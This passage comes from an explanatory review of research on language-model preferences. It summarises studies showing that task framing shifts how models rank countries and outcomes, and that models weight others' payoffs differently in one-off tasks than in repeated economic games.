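If a model does switch between rankings, something in the prompt may determine which one it uses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of the model's task. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral version, they got only the question. None of the prompts told the models to play a different character, and the models could reason before answering.

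In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as how beautiful their people are or how democratic they are. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about what chance would produce.

Once again, the effect extended beyond values. Across the five models, changing the task affected 40% of tests on matters of taste and 31% of tests on factual traits, including life expectancy. If a model ranks countries by life expectancy differently in a video script than in a news article, the difference isn't a change in its values.

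In the second experiment, the researchers fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's rankings nearly always agreed on which outcomes were very good or very bad. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For example, seven of the outcomes were preventing one death in a particular world region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of these for school essays, two for video scripts, and none for the other tasks.

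Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five tasks. For the typical pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the effect of the task, because noise alone would make the ratios differ, and a ratio becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero.

If these shifts come from values that are stable within each context, some feature of the context must explain them. Formality doesn't fit the results. Reddit posts and video scripts are both informal, but an outcome's rank differed between them by 2.9 places on average, compared with 1.9 places between video scripts and school essays, which are more formal.

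The shifts also follow a pattern. All five models moved towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the generally richer Global North when given the question alone. This neutral prompt therefore doesn't show a model's values free of context.

A change of task may also change a model's prediction of what suits the text without changing its values. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user's expectations. Similarly, a journalist might make different choices for a tabloid and a medical journal without valuing anything differently. To test this, researchers could have the model make the same choice in two tasks where the choice has real consequences and readers never see it.

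### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, have developed the noise approach furthest. They specify several kinds of error and estimate them together with the preferences. In their model, an outcome's utility is proportional to

m[(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome.

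Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. A language model may depart from these preferences by choosing imprecisely, lapsing at random, repeating its last move, or giving later rounds too little weight or none.

Suppose a language model puts little money into a common fund that pays off in later rounds. It may be selfish, or it may not be looking ahead. An analysis that ignored planning errors would count both as selfishness. The researchers estimate preferences and errors together, so their uncertainty about the errors carries into their estimates of the preferences. They also assume in advance that large departures from the best choice are unlikely, which limits how much of the model's behavior they can attribute to errors.

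The researchers tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games with a scripted partner. The players could contribute to a common fund, pay to avoid a collective loss, or draw on a resource that could run out. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the models didn't have to guess it. The models also completed 15 one-off tasks, such as dividing money or paying to help the environment, mostly based on tasks that economists and psychologists use with people.

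All three language models showed very different preferences in the two formats. In the one-off tasks, they gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games.

Poor planning doesn't explain the difference. In the last round of all three games, when there was nothing left to plan for, all three language models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the one-off tasks predicted. Random error around one set of weights, at least in the forms that Abels and colleagues allow, can't easily explain the choices in both formats.

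Preferences carried over better between games. A fit to one game predicted choices in the others with some success, although the fit captures a language model's habitual errors as well as its weights. We would expect this result if the model's values were stable but depended on context, and the relevant feature of the context was that the situation is a game.

The two formats also differed in what was at stake. Some one-off tasks offered to retire permits for carbon emissions, while the games counted abstract environmental units. A respondent with one stable set of values could reasonably care more about carbon emissions than about those units.

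To check their method, the researchers described 23 sets of priorities to the language models and estimated the weights from the models' choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tasks, so the method can detect known differences in priorities. But it doesn't always recover the intended weight. When models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in the game about a collective loss and 0.42 in the one about a shared resource. Using less of the resource can also raise a player's earnings, so choices in that game may not reveal which aim the player had. An estimated weight can therefore differ between formats even when the preference is the same.

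### What the five explanations predict

In the next table, a "lasting" fall or cycle is one that would still appear with more repetitions at a temperature above 0. The predictions assume that errors are symmetric and that each ladder changes only what it is meant to change.

| Explanation | Improving an outcome | Choosing among three outcomes | Changing the task or format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error around one value | No lasting falls | No lasting cycles | The same ranking, apart from noise |
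| Systematic distortion of one value | Lasting falls for some wordings, which shrink when researchers average over many | Lasting cycles only if the distortion depends on the pair | Shifts that a bias estimated on some options can predict for others |
| Stable values relative to context | No lasting falls within one context | No lasting cycles within one context | The same ranking wherever the relevant feature is the same |
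| Competing value orders | No lasting falls if every order favours the improvement | Lasting cycles possible, with rates adding up to at most 200% | The same few rankings, in different proportions |
| No underlying value | Lasting falls wherever the wording doesn't suggest an order | Any pattern | Old answers predict new ones only if the prompts share cues |

The no-value reading rules out the fewest results, so a model's apparent inconsistency is only weak evidence for it. Its riskiest prediction is in the last column. If a model's earlier choices predict its answers to a question with new wording, answer options and subject matter, shared cues are less likely to explain the match.

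Competing orders and context-relative values can be hard to tell apart, because both allow the ranking to change with the task. Researchers could estimate a few rankings from four of the writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues used and test whether some mixture of them fits the choices in the fifth. A mixture should fit if the models have competing orders. If the fifth task needs its own ranking, its context would have to matter in a way that the other four didn't reveal.
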